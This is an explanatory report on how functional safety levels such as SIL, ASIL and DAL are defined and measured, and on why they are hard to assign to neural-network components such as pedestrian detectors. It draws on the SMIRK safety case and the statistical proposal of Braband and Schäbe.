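# Safety levels for AI components: how they are defined and measured, and what stands in the way

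## What a safety level is and what it assumes about a component

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protection that must act to work, such as a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard but falls outside the field because it protects passively. Other examples of functional safety are shutdown systems in chemical plants, railway signalling and anti-lock brakes. People can die if such a system fails when it is needed, so engineers give it a safety level, a grade that limits how often it may fail dangerously and sets how carefully they must build it. The best-known scheme comes from IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. Carmakers, railways, process plants and machine builders have since adapted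 it for their own industries.

The first edition of IEC 61508 appeared between 1998 and 2000, when programmers specified a safety system's behaviour directly. Manufacturers now want to use learned components for some of this work. These are parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a camera system that recognises pedestrians. To work out what level such a component could hold, we first need to know what a level means and what it assumes about the component.

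### From a hazard to a level

In a short guide to its standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When workers lift the cover to clean the blade, a switch on the hinge cuts the motor and applies a brake. This is a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a particular hazard.

Engineers must complete two analyses before anyone designs the interlock. Hazard analysis determines what the safety function must do. Here, if someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the blade must stop within one second. Risk assessment determines how certain it must be that the blade stops in time. This depends on how bad the injury would be, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and on how often people lift the cover, which might be many times a day or less than once a month. In the guide's example,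 the result is safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), on a scale from 1 to 4 where 4 is the strictest.

For some hazards, engineers can calculate the required level from the risk. Suppose that a reactor vessel without protection would burst once in ten years, and that the operator and the regulator would tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The protection may then fail on at most one in 500 of the occasions when it is needed, or 0.2 per cent, which is a SIL 2 requirement. Each further tenfold reduction in risk adds a level, up to SIL 4. If SIL 4 would not be enough, the designers need a different kind of safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve. Where figures are lacking, engineers judge the level using matrices of likelihood and consequence.

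IEC 61508 expresses the target in two ways. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, it limits the probability of failure when the function is called upon. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it limits the dangerous failure rate, which is the expected number of hazardous failures per hour of operation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure per demand (once a year or less) |
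|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The two columns differ by a factor of ten thousand, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). If workers lift the blade cover every day, the left-hand column applies, and SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running.

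### Cars and aircraft

The road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, is derived from IEC 61508 but grades differently. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Analysts score a hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* sets out. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the likelihood of being in that situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability, which measures whether the driver could still prevent the harm, runs from C0 to C3. A hazard that scores zero on any scale is not graded. The following grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces from the standard, gives the results for the remaining combinations. Each cell lists the results for C1, C2 and C3 in that order, and QM ("quality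 management") means that ordinary good practice is enough.

| Exposure | Severity S1 | Severity S2 | Severity S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| E3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4 | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

The grid gives the same result as adding the three class numbers. A sum of ten gives D, nine C, eight B, seven A, and anything lower QM. Loss of braking on all four wheels is usually rated D, a failed headlight B and a failed tail light A.

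Controllability can change the ASIL considerably with no change to the electronics. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA commissioned a study of a generic system that keeps a car centred in its lane. For a driver who stays engaged, the analysts rated the five hazards they identified from ASIL B to ASIL D. When the driver might be inattentive, or the car was doing the driving, they rated all five ASIL D because they could no longer count on anyone to take the steering wheel.

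In aviation, the safety level is called the development assurance level (DAL), and it is determined by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| DAL A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft with many deaths |
| DAL B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people |
| DAL C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew |
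| DAL D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or some inconvenience |
| DAL E | No effect on safety |

Tables that line up the three scales are common, and many put ASIL D beside SIL 3. ISO 26262 contains no such conversion, with good reason, since a SIL limits how often a function may fail while an ASIL grades a hazard. Slides by the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, list the separation of this grade from a failure rate among the standard's strengths. A later part of ISO 26262 does set hardware targets for the stricter ASILs. Electronic Design calls the SIL one-dimensional and the ASIL three-dimensional. This describes the results fairly, although the choice of a SIL also depends on severity and frequency of exposure, as the blade cover example shows.

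A DAL is based on the worst effect of a failure and ignores how often people are exposed to the hazard. A guard on a machine that workers open once a month may need a lower SIL than a guard on one they open every hour, but a scale based only on the worst effect would give both guards the same level. The highest levels also cover different disasters. ASIL D covers at most what can happen to a full passenger van and the people around it, while DAL A covers the loss of an airliner. Published comparisons therefore differ on whether ASIL D is equivalent to DAL A, equivalent to DAL B, or somewhere between them.

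Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" have similar names to SILs, but they grade how dangerous a frontier model's own capabilities are, for example in helping someone build a biological weapon, and set out which safeguards those capabilities call for. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see these levels as a potential analogue to SILs and would like industry standards to support them, but the levels include no failure rate for a safety function.

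### A number for wear, rigour for mistakes

Every SIL has two parts, because equipment fails in two ways. The contacts of a relay, for example, may weld together after years of switching. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but a manufacturer can test thousands of them and publish a failure rate. The table of probabilities applies directly to random hardware failures like this one, because engineers can calculate the failure rate of the whole from the published rates of its parts.

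A programmer who types "greater than" where the design has "less than" creates a systematic fault. Every copy of the product contains the fault from the start and fails whenever the triggering condition arises, so testing a thousand copies would reveal no more than testing one. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) stresses that all software faults are of this type. Khlaaf considers measuring the safety of software as if its failures were random to be technically infeasible, and a poor way to find the design errors that cause them.

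Conventional software therefore doesn't normally get a measured failure rate. Instead, its developers follow a level of rigour, which is a set of methods for development and checking. Higher levels require more demanding methods. Developers may have to test every branch of the program, and at the higher levels the tests often have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For cars, an informal description of the design is enough at ASIL B, but ISO 26262 highly recommends a semi-formal modelling language at C and D. The step from B to C is the most expensive on the scale.

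The standards treat SIL 3 methods as equivalent to SIL 3 hardware, but this is a convention, since nobody derives a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour from a list of methods. The convention becomes nearly circular when a supplier calls a program SIL 3 because it was developed using the SIL 3 process. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), which was written for NHTSA and compares six standards, concludes that severity can serve as the only measure of risk for software, much as it does in DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software. On that view, the grade reflects how much care the consequences of a failure justify, not how probable the failure is.

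### How a component gets a level

Strictly speaking, a safety level applies to a whole safety function, not to a single component. The function depends on everything from sensor to actuator. For the blade, IEC lists the interlock switch, the circuit, the contactors, the motor and the brake. When a component is given a level, as in "SIL 2 software", this is shorthand for saying that it is fit for use in a function of that level.

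The numerical target is shared among the parts. If the failure of any one part defeats the blade guard, the dangerous failure rates of the parts add up, and the sum has to stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The switch might be allowed a tenth of that, the control circuit three tenths and the brake half, which leaves a tenth in reserve. For rigour, the weakest part sets the limit, so one carelessly developed controller limits the whole function, however well the other parts are made. If one system carries out several safety functions, the strictest level among them applies to the whole system, unless the designers can show that the functions are sufficiently independent.

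In cars, safety requirements inherit their level from the hazards they address. The lane-centring study gave each of its five hazards an ASIL and passed these on to 47 functional safety requirements for the system and its components. Designers can also split a level between redundant parts. For example, two headlight circuits, each developed to ASIL A, can together satisfy an ASIL B requirement if no single cause can put out both. The part of the standard that covers such splitting, ISO (2018), also contains the analysis of dependent failures, because the second circuit adds little unless it fails independently of the first. It would be hard to show this independence for two neural networks trained on the same pictures.

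### The chain that training breaks

Most of the methods that make up a level of rigour compare the result of one stage of the work with the result of the stage before it. The first result is the specification, a statement of required behaviour against which any output can be judged right or wrong. For the blade, it requires a stop within one second of the cover opening by 5 millimetres. The designers might choose a switch that opens at 3 millimetres, a controller that reads it every hundredth of a second, and a brake that needs 0.6 seconds, and then show that the times add up to less than one second. A programmer writes the instruction that cuts the power, and a reviewer traces it back to the design. A tester then lifts the cover by 5 millimetres and times how long the blade takes to stop. If it takes 1.2 seconds, everyone agrees that the test has failed, and somebody can find the part at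 fault and change it.

If a designer replaces the cover with a camera and a neural network that must recognise a hand near the blade, the hazard analysis and the requirement that the blade stop in time still apply. The difficulty starts in the more detailed specification, where someone has to define what counts as a hand in an image precisely enough to settle every case, including a hand in a glove or half behind a cloth. Developers mostly supply labelled example images instead.

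The link from design to behaviour is also lost. The developers choose the network's structure and training procedure, but as Khlaaf puts it, these determine only how the model learns, not what it learns. The rules for telling a hand from a cloth are contained in many numerical weights that no one wrote, so a reviewer has no line of code to trace back to a requirement. The network can miss the hand even if the program that runs it has no errors.

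Testing is also much less informative. A typical image network processes every picture with the same arithmetic, so one picture can exercise nearly all the code, and 100 per cent code coverage is almost meaningless. For the hinged cover, tests at 5 and 10 millimetres support a conclusion about 7, but pictures of hands have no such ordering, so tests on two of them do not support a similar conclusion about a third. Mistakes are harder to repair too. Developers can add pictures and retrain the network, but they cannot be sure that correcting one mistake will leave all other answers unchanged.

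Khlaaf concludes that following the methods of IEC 61508 cannot by itself make failures of a learned component acceptably rare. She still wants those methods used for the surrounding software, citing a case in which a numerical error in ordinary code led to uncontrolled acceleration. The standard has changed only slightly since. Voting on the third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and the new scope mentions artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. However, according to the list of changes from IEC (2026), the related requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis and refer to outside guidance for the rest.

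ISO 26262 also assumes that malfunctions can be treated separately from nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. The standard covers only malfunctions. This separation is reasonable for a brake controller, but it doesn't hold for a learned component. A camera system can dangerously overlook a pedestrian in poor light even when it has no broken part and no programming error.

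Such misses are systematic, meaning that a fixed network given exactly the same image will normally make the same mistake again. They look random from outside because the images vary endlessly, and developers routinely report them as a percentage of a test set. One obstacle to entering that percentage in the failure budget next to the relay's failure rate is the amount of testing it would take. An earlier obstacle is that misses can't be counted until someone decides which objects the camera had to find.

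## Specifying a pedestrian detector

An automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes when a car is about to hit someone and the driver has not reacted. Engineers can say quite precisely what the system must do for the car as a whole. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) requires that emergency braking never take the car out of a known set of safe situations, called the safety envelope. On a test track, anyone can see whether the car stopped before reaching the dummy.

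The camera's detector has to draw a box around each person in an image, which poses the same difficulty as the hand near the blade. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suspect in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that nobody can write a complete specification for such a task. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules can only partly define such categories and that examples are needed for the rest.

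Rules can settle some cases. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), an object with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, and an object 8 feet tall or more almost certainly isn't. These rules don't settle the case of a wheelchair user, a person whose head is behind a road sign, or the many short objects that aren't people. Writing the first rule in formal logic doesn't help much, because the program then needs definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to give in pixels than a definition of "pedestrian".

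The specification must also define who counts as a pedestrian. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, relabelled the Caltech benchmark, a well-known set of street videos from Los Angeles, and had to make rules for posters, statues and crowds. Their annotators marked these as areas to ignore, so detections there do not affect a detector's score. *PCICF* (2025) repeats an example from ISO 21448, the companion to ISO 26262 for hazards that arise without a malfunction. In that example, detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the walkers in the training data.

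Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by specifying a different requirement. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is specifiable, and a conventional program with radar or lidar can do it. Because every pedestrian is an obstacle, this requirement is stronger than one to detect only pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose a rule for the start of development that if a programmed component can acceptably meet the safety requirement, developers must not use machine learning. This rule would not exclude every pedestrian detector, because a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles has to distinguish which one is a person, and a car that brakes hard for every cardboard box endangers the traffic behind it.

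### What remains of ISO 26262

Developers who pass the gate have to work without many of the methods that give an ASIL its meaning. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to a single software unit. About 40 per cent of those 34, including the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, have no meaning for a learned component. Others, such as testing at boundary values, carry over unchanged. Some need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which a reviewer goes through the code step by step.

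The later report separates the effect of a missing specification from that of an unreadable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| What the developers lack | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| A readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

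A neural network for detecting pedestrians lacks both. The table has no row for that case, but going by the lower figure in each column, at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the tests still apply. These figures are shares of a list of methods, so they don't measure how much those methods contribute to safety.

Salay and Czarnecki would require two documents in place of the complete specification: the strongest partial specification of behaviour that the developers can write, and a set of requirements for the training and testing data. They would also add conventional safeguards around the detector. For instance, if the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, a programmed rule could take over and treat anything under 8 feet tall as a person.

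Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, lists "specifiability" among seven main obstacles to certifying learned components. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reply to arguments of this kind that much of the trouble comes from the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, whatever technology they use. They are right about the car's behaviour. Writing the detector by hand would not make it any easier to define a person in pixels either, though it would give reviewers a written rule to check.

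### SMIRK, a worked example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a deliberately small, open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York with six stages: defining the scope, deriving safety requirements for the learned component, assembling the data, training the model, verifying it on data not used in training, and testing it inside the whole system. The method calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

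SMIRK first uses radar to detect objects. If the car would reach an object in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. When it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the result, using a second network that rejects images too different from the training data and some simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. If the safety cage accepts the detection, the car brakes as hard as it can.

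The operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, is a single-lane country road on a clear day with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The hazard analysis identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The team judged that either could kill. They also judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot counteract ghost braking. Four of the numerical requirements limit these errors. The results below come from the 208,884 images in the verification data.

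| Requirement | Limit in the test | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

None of these limits is derived from a tolerable rate of accidents. The 93 per cent figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then confirmed by experiment that it suited SMIRK. An earlier research paper inspired the limits on misses and false detections. The four-second trigger has a firmer basis, since the team took it from an existing design and checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

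The tests don't always match the requirements as written. The fourth requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of the five-image runs, but the test allowed 3 per cent. With the safety cage, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of runs, so it passes the test but fails the requirement. In the first row, the team divided the correct detections by all images, including those with nobody in them, so even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3 per cent. Counting only images that contain a pedestrian gives 99.9 per cent for the detector alone and 98.0 per cent with the cage.

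The safety cage brought false detections below the limit, but it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the additional misses, 92 per cent involved one simulated figure, a construction worker. The second network had learned what is normal from three other figures in casual and business clothes, and it apparently classified the worker as an anomaly. All three figures in the verification data walked through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. On that basis, SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 9 per cent of those images, above the 7 per cent limit that it met on average.

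Many of SMIRK's "false" detections were real people with badly fitting boxes. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by its box and the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Before the cage was applied, about half of the 330 false detections within 80 metres were children, for whom braking would have been right.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian. It still hit the pedestrian in two of these scenarios, where the pedestrian started 15 and 20 metres in front of the car. It never braked for a cone, cube, sphere or pyramid.

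Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the detector had little practice in telling people from other things. The team did not design it for people sitting or lying on the road. The detector found 84 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the image, and 78 per cent with the cage.

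### Substitutes for a specification

The most developed substitute is a set of detailed requirements for the data. SMIRK's data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, it had to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and bounding boxes could be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary. Developers can check such requirements by counting and measuring, and recent work makes them more exact. For an emergency braking system in dense cities, *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) specifies at least 10 per cent wheelchair users, 15 per cent e-scooter riders and 5 per cent children, with at least 5 per cent of road users more than half hidden. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) turns requirements into pass-or-fail tests. In one, a sample fails if more than 70 per cent of the pedestrian is hidden.

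These requirements specify what the data must contain, but not what the detector must do with any other image. It is also unclear why 10 per cent wheelchair users is enough. The SMIRK team, for example, required images of every type of pedestrian in the domain, and the data set as a whole had them, but the construction worker appeared only in the part reserved for verification.

Data can serve as a specification only if the labels are right, and often they aren't. Penquitt (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had crowdworkers recheck the pedestrians in KITTI, a popular set of street images, and reports that 18 per cent of the original labels were missing or inaccurate. Even the best automatic methods for finding such errors missed up to 66 per cent of them. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), annotators corrected 97 KITTI images by hand and added 430 boxes,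 but 425 of those were for cars, and most of the changes to pedestrian labels adjusted existing boxes. The number of errors in a data set also depends partly on how they are defined. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that the required overlap between boxes strongly affects whether a label counts as missing or misplaced.

Partial properties apply to every possible image, not just those in the data set. The most useful kind is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way. If F is a function that answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" and g is a change such as moving the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow, then F(g(I)) = F(I) must hold for every image I. Developers can build an invariant into the training, test it without labels, or monitor it while the car is driving. But an invariant only makes the answers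 consistent, and a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every invariant of this kind. Enough snow will also hide the pedestrian, so someone has to decide how much snow the invariant covers.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to set how much image damage a vision component must tolerate. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or a different brightness. Hu and colleagues measured the visible damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which human performance fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. Up to that point, a vision component must be as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.

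This is an advance because it bases the meaning of "small" in "small changes" on evidence. However, the thresholds are specific to the images. The threshold for frost was 0.61 on a second, low-resolution set of images. The requirement is also relative. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a network passes because it is right about one in three original images and one in three altered images. They tested the recognition of cars in whole images, so a pedestrian detector would need new experiments.

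The choice of human baseline also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to mark pedestrians in single frames from the Caltech videos, without limiting them to a fifth of a second. At a setting where detectors found about 95 per cent of pedestrians, the best detectors of 2015 made ten times as many errors as the experts. But when the researchers required 80 per cent overlap with the official labels instead of 50, the experts lost their clear lead because the labels were inaccurate. The labellers had marked some frames and interpolated the rest in straight lines, although people bob up and down when they walk. Comparing detectors with humans therefore still requires correct labels.

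The remaining substitute is to restrict the domain until the definition becomes manageable. SMIRK restricts it about as far as possible. In the simulator, "these pixels show a person" has a complete definition, because the program that draws the figure determines which pixels belong to it. The demographics of the domain are a catalogue of eight figures. A real country road has no such definition or catalogue, and narrowing the domain does not limit who may walk there.

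The car must also detect when it has left the domain. SMIRK's anomaly check at first examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not distinguish a cone from a pedestrian. The team then limited it to the area around each detected object. This version can reject a false detection but has nothing to examine when the detector misses someone.

### Why equal scores can mean different things

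Each of these substitutes leaves choices to the developers, and those choices change the score. The clearest evidence comes from scoring the same detector against different labels. *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reports a miss rate of 9.6 per cent on the original Caltech labels and 7.3 per cent on the corrected ones. *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reports that the same change of labels cut another detector's miss rate by about a third, from 6.45 to 4.36 per cent.

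The choice of scenes affects the miss rate much more. The detection method in *PedHunter* (2019) had a miss rate of 2.31 per cent on Caltech, 8.32 per cent on CityPersons, 39.5 per cent on CrowdHuman and 53.6 per cent on SUR-PED. The first two figures cover only a subset called "Reasonable", which leaves out very small and heavily hidden pedestrians.

A test that ignores pedestrians who appear small in the image can leave out people the car would have to brake for. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a set of road images from the infrared sensor maker Lynred, calculates how small a pedestrian an emergency braking system has to detect. A child one metre tall would measure 16.5 pixels on one of the company's sensors and 23.3 on another. A test that ignores everyone under 20 pixels would leave out this child on the first sensor but not on the second.

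The term "miss rate" covers different measurements. The usual Caltech figure is an average over detector settings that produce between one false detection per hundred images and one per image. SMIRK's team counted misses at a single setting, with a limit of one false detection per thousand images. SMIRK's miss rate of 0.18 per cent on an empty simulated road therefore can't be ranked against PedHunter's 2.31 per cent in Los Angeles. The requirements also differ, since SMIRK is allowed to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, while the DARS example counts any missed road user within that distance as a safety failure.

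Suppose two suppliers each offer a detector that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians. A carmaker could run both on the same images, with the same labels and the same rules for size and overlap, and learn which does better on that test. To give either a safety level, the carmaker would also have to know which misses lead to a collision. ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for AI safety, takes the requirements for the whole system as given. Nolte and colleagues point out that it provides no specific method for tracing those requirements to the learned component.

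## Counting AI errors within a SIL failure budget

Once developers have defined which people a detector had to find, they can count how many it missed. They then have to decide whether that count can go into a safety function's failure budget, alongside the failure rates of the relay and the brake. IEC 61508 appears at first to rule this out above SIL 1.

### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition, which is still in force, contains a table of techniques for structuring safety software. The table lists artificial intelligence for "fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers may still use a technique with this rating, but they have to justify it and the assessor has to agree.

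In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband and Schäbe argue that this row leaves the main question open. Braband worked for the railway signalling maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They note that the standard explains the row in terms of programs that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance. Such a program acts after part of the control system has broken, and it changes how the rest works in ways that are hard to predict. The row doesn't mention networks that do a normal job in a system with no faults, such as watching for hands near a blade.

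Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, read the standards more strictly, as forbidding any safety requirement that includes probabilistic behaviour and any design with an explicit probability of failing its requirements. Their reason is that a learned component can give a wrong output even if its developers carried out every step correctly. The wording of the row favours the narrower reading, but this objection doesn't depend on the row. Braband and Schäbe accept that the standard requires predictable behaviour, but reply that behaviour can be statistically predictable, so that engineers know how often a network will be wrong without knowing which images it will get wrong.

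Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 has closed, and the edition is due in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. In a draft of the volume on techniques, IEC (2025) replaced the explanation of AI for fault correction with "Not Used", its label for deleted techniques. The draft scope on the British standards body BSI's page *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* divides AI software into three technology classes. The standard applies directly to the first class and, together with a separate specification, to the second.

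The same scope allows a SIL for the hardware that runs software of any class. That SIL limits how often the chip fails, but a network on a working chip can still fail to detect the hand. The published lists of changes, including the one from IEC (2026) for the software part, contain no method for deriving a SIL from a network's errors, so the new edition doesn't replace Braband and Schäbe's 2020 proposal.

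### The network as a statistical model

Their proposal first assigns the SIL through a hazard analysis that treats any control system as a black box, because a blade that fails to stop causes the same injury whether a switch or a neural network is at fault. A nursing robot that carries patients would surely need a SIL, while an assistance system that a human can always override would normally need none. Only the rules for assessing whether a system achieves its SIL may differ for AI.

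The assessor then examines the model itself. Braband and Schäbe treat a neural network as a very complicated version of fitting a line to points on a graph, which can go wrong in familiar ways. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small data sets that give the same best-fitting line and the same summary statistics to two decimal places. One is an ordinary scatter around a line and another follows a curve. In the third, a single outlier tilts the line, and in the fourth, one extreme point alone determines the slope. An assessor who had only the statistics could not tell these cases apart. Similarly, an assessor can't tell from a network's overall accuracy whether the model has the right form or whether its data resemble what it will meet in use. Braband and Schäbe therefore want manufacturers to disclose the model to the assessor. They also suggest limiting critical systems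 to certain types of model, because flexible models are harder to analyse.

Braband and Schäbe rely on a theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough nodes can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. They suggest using such a network and choosing the number of nodes by a convergence criterion. This part of their analysis is weaker than it looks, because the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training on a limited set of pictures may not find those weights, and a network that fits those pictures perfectly can still be wrong on pictures that fall between them.

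Finally, the engineers count the network's error probability as part of the budget for random dangerous failures. For a SIL 1 function that acts at most once a year, the probability of failure on demand may be up to 0.1. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of this to the hardware and half to the AI.

### A classifier with one measurement

They illustrate the calculation with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement, X. For the blade guard, "left" could be a hand and "right" a cloth. In each group, X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and spread σ. The system answers "left" if X is at most some threshold z and "right" if it is higher. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the two error probabilities are:

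- α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L), the probability of calling a "left" object "right"
- β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R), the probability of calling a "right" object "left"

For the guard, α is the dangerous error, because the blade keeps turning near a hand. β only stops the machine for a cloth.

Suppose hands have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A threshold of 1.96 then gives α = 0.025, so the system misses one hand in forty. In practice nobody knows the mean and spread exactly, and the developers have to estimate them from samples. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with an unfavourable but still plausible value, called a confidence bound. For α, these are an upper bound for the mean of the hands and an upper bound for their spread. (Their text gives the right directions for the means, but their printed formulas reverse them.)

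Each bound has a probability γ of being wrong, and α depends on two of them. In the worst case, every decision is wrong whenever a bound is wrong, so α + 2γ must be counted against the budget. Braband and Schäbe divide the AI's share of 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125 for each bound. The table uses these figures for samples that happen to have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.

| Knowledge about hands | Bound on α if the threshold stays at 1.96 | Threshold that keeps α at 2.5% |
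|---|---|---|
| Exact mean and spread | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| Estimates from 1,000 samples | 3.6% | 2.13 |
| Estimates from 20 samples | 18% | 3.58 |

With only 20 samples of hands, the developers have to move the threshold much closer to the cloths, so the machine stops needlessly more often. If cloths have a mean of 5 and a spread of 1, raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3.58 increases the share of cloths that stop the machine from about 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent.

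For SIL 4, the permitted probability of failure on demand is 0.0001. The same split leaves 0.0025 per cent for α, and if the mean and spread were known exactly, a threshold of 4.06 would be enough. Such a small increase in the threshold gives a thousandfold improvement only because the measurements are assumed to follow a bell curve. If the developers knew the mean and spread but not the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any shape, would guarantee only that no more than 1/(1 + 4.06²), or 5.7 per cent, of hands lie beyond the threshold. This is more than 2,000 times the permitted share. Twenty or even 1,000 samples contain almost no information about events that should occur once in 40,000 cases, so they can hardly test whether the bell curve holds that far from the mean.

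Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes the true model is known. They end by challenging other researchers to make a safety argument for a classifier of points on a plane when nobody knows the process that generated the points. This problem has only two dimensions, while an image has thousands. They conclude that if no one can make such an argument under assumptions that engineers can check, at least some types of AI can't be used for safety.

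They see two ways to avoid such an assessment. Manufacturers can use AI only where its errors have no critical consequences, or they can add a simple conventional system, with the necessary SIL, that checks every dangerous decision. Morikawa and Matsubara also propose a separate monitor, which would take over the level originally assigned to the network. A monitor can easily block a command to exceed a speed limit, but to catch a hand that the network missed, it would have to detect the hand itself. A monitor that could do this would make the network unnecessary for safety.

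### From errors per decision to failures per hour

The classifier's budget is a probability per demand, but most functions that use a camera work continuously and need a rate per hour. Around the same time, Henrik Putzer promoted a measure called λ_AI for such uses. According to fortiss' *Artificial intelligence for sure AI quality is now verifiable*, he is a software expert at fortiss, the Bavarian research institute that led development of VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German standard for trustworthy autonomous systems. Braband and Schäbe describe λ_AI as similar to a hazard rate and complain that Putzer doesn't define it concisely.

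The complaint matters because using the symbol λ implies more knowledge than engineers have. For a relay, λ is the number of failures per hour of operation among relays of that type. To define λ for a neural network, engineers would have to specify whether an error on a single image counts as a failure, which errors are dangerous, and under what conditions the errors were measured. These choices change the result by many orders of magnitude.

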